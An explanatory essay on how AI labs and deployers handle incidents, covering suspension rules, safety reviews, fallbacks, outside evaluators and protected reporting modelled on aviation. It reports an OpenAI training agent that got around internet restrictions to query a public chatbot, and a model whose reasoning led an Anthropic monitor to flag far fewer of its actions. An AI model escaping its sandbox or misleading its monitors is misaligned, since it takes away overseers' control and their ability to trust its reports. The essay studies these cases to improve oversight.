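Anthropic's first search for other cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, missed the fourth incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other incidents as serious as the first four.

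OpenAI paused training after a less damaging event. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which left people confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

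OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Its safety argument for more than one training run had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. The company decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more security testing. It abandoned the model involved. Training resumed on 1 October, after AI agents trying to break out of the restricted environments found further flaws and the company fixed them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

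### Who can order a suspension

The two-and-a-half-hour delay is surprising because OpenAI already had a rule for such cases. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that staff had 30 minutes to show that an alert was false, or they had to pause the run immediately. If that rule covered the September run, staff stopped it about two hours late.

The rule is still a good one because it leads to a pause when there is uncertainty. The threshold formula favours pausing when leaving a faulty system running would be much worse than pausing a sound one. A hospital could let any senior doctor or pharmacist suspend a type of recommendation for a few hours, and require someone with more authority to approve its return. The person approving its return should not be responsible for the project's budget or deadlines.

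At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. This wording lets the company decide which cases go further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If something went wrong, the documentation would at least make clear which assumption had failed.

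A deployer may have the authority to suspend a system but be unable to repair it or return to an older version. Tessa and GPT-4o both became harmful through updates, so a deployer should insist on advance notice of changes and the right to keep or restore the previous version.

### Fallbacks and the harm of withdrawal

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the previous model. NEDA was in a worse position because it withdrew Tessa two days before its human-staffed helpline was due to close on 1 June 2023. NEDA denied that Tessa was a replacement for the helpline, but people looking for help were about to lose both.

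A fallback needs trained people and working equipment, and staff have to practise using it. Suspending a system can also lead to more errors, because doctors lose its good advice. In the electronic prescribing experiment, correct support prevented 58.8% of errors. If doctors would make 100 errors a week without support, suspending a system that effective for a week would add about 59 errors. The hospital should weigh those against the errors the fault would cause, and limit the suspension to opioid doses if the review shows that the rest of the system is sound.

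After an earlier pause in August 2026, OpenAI first moved its safety and alignment work to more secure environments, while many other projects stayed on hold. A hospital could likewise start by restoring the functions whose absence does the most harm, after checking each one.

### When the party at fault runs the review

Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents was more favourable to its models than the evidence justified. The company corrected it within six weeks, admitted a training mistake and published the transcript of the worst incident. It also gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

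If an AI system helps with the review, the reasoning of the system under review can mislead it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A hospital that asks a prescribing system to explain its own error runs a similar risk, so reviewers should examine what the system did before reading its explanation.

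A provider can also define the problem too narrowly. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026) criticises the company's public account of its July failures for not tracing them to the written requirements the model had broken. One of the two requirements had only easy tests, and the other had none. In contrast, Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o problem to a good engineering report on an outage, after calling the first one thin.

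Outside reviewers can help if they have enough access and freedom to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. TheZvi quotes the terms for one, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Earlier, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and The Straits Times noted that they had not verified the company's fixes.

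Companies also decide much of what the public hears. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process in September 2026 and came with six reports. California has since sued the company over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The six reports and the 80 alleged incidents may not be comparable, and no court has yet tested the state's claims.

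### Protected reporting in aviation

Even an independent reviewer can examine only the failures they know about. The airline industry learned this from a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

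The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could punish them. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. NASA can't penalise pilots, and it removes identifying details before sharing reports. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

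A similar reporting system for AI would be most useful for near misses. The doctor who catches the 50 mg dose has little reason to report it if the hospital might ask why the patient's records were wrong, or why the same doctor approved a high dose last week. A neutral body could collect reports from many hospitals and notice that the same software had merged records in several of them. It would need the software version and the saved inputs as well as the doctor's account, and it would have to remove patients' details.

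Voluntary reports can't show how often a system fails, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Operators also can't report errors they never notice. Pilots have an extra reason to report hazards because they could die in a crash themselves, whereas a caseworker or drone operator is rarely the person at risk. NASA can't order anyone to fix a fault, but it sends alerts to the FAA and others who can. A similar reporting program for AI would need a regulator or provider obliged to respond.
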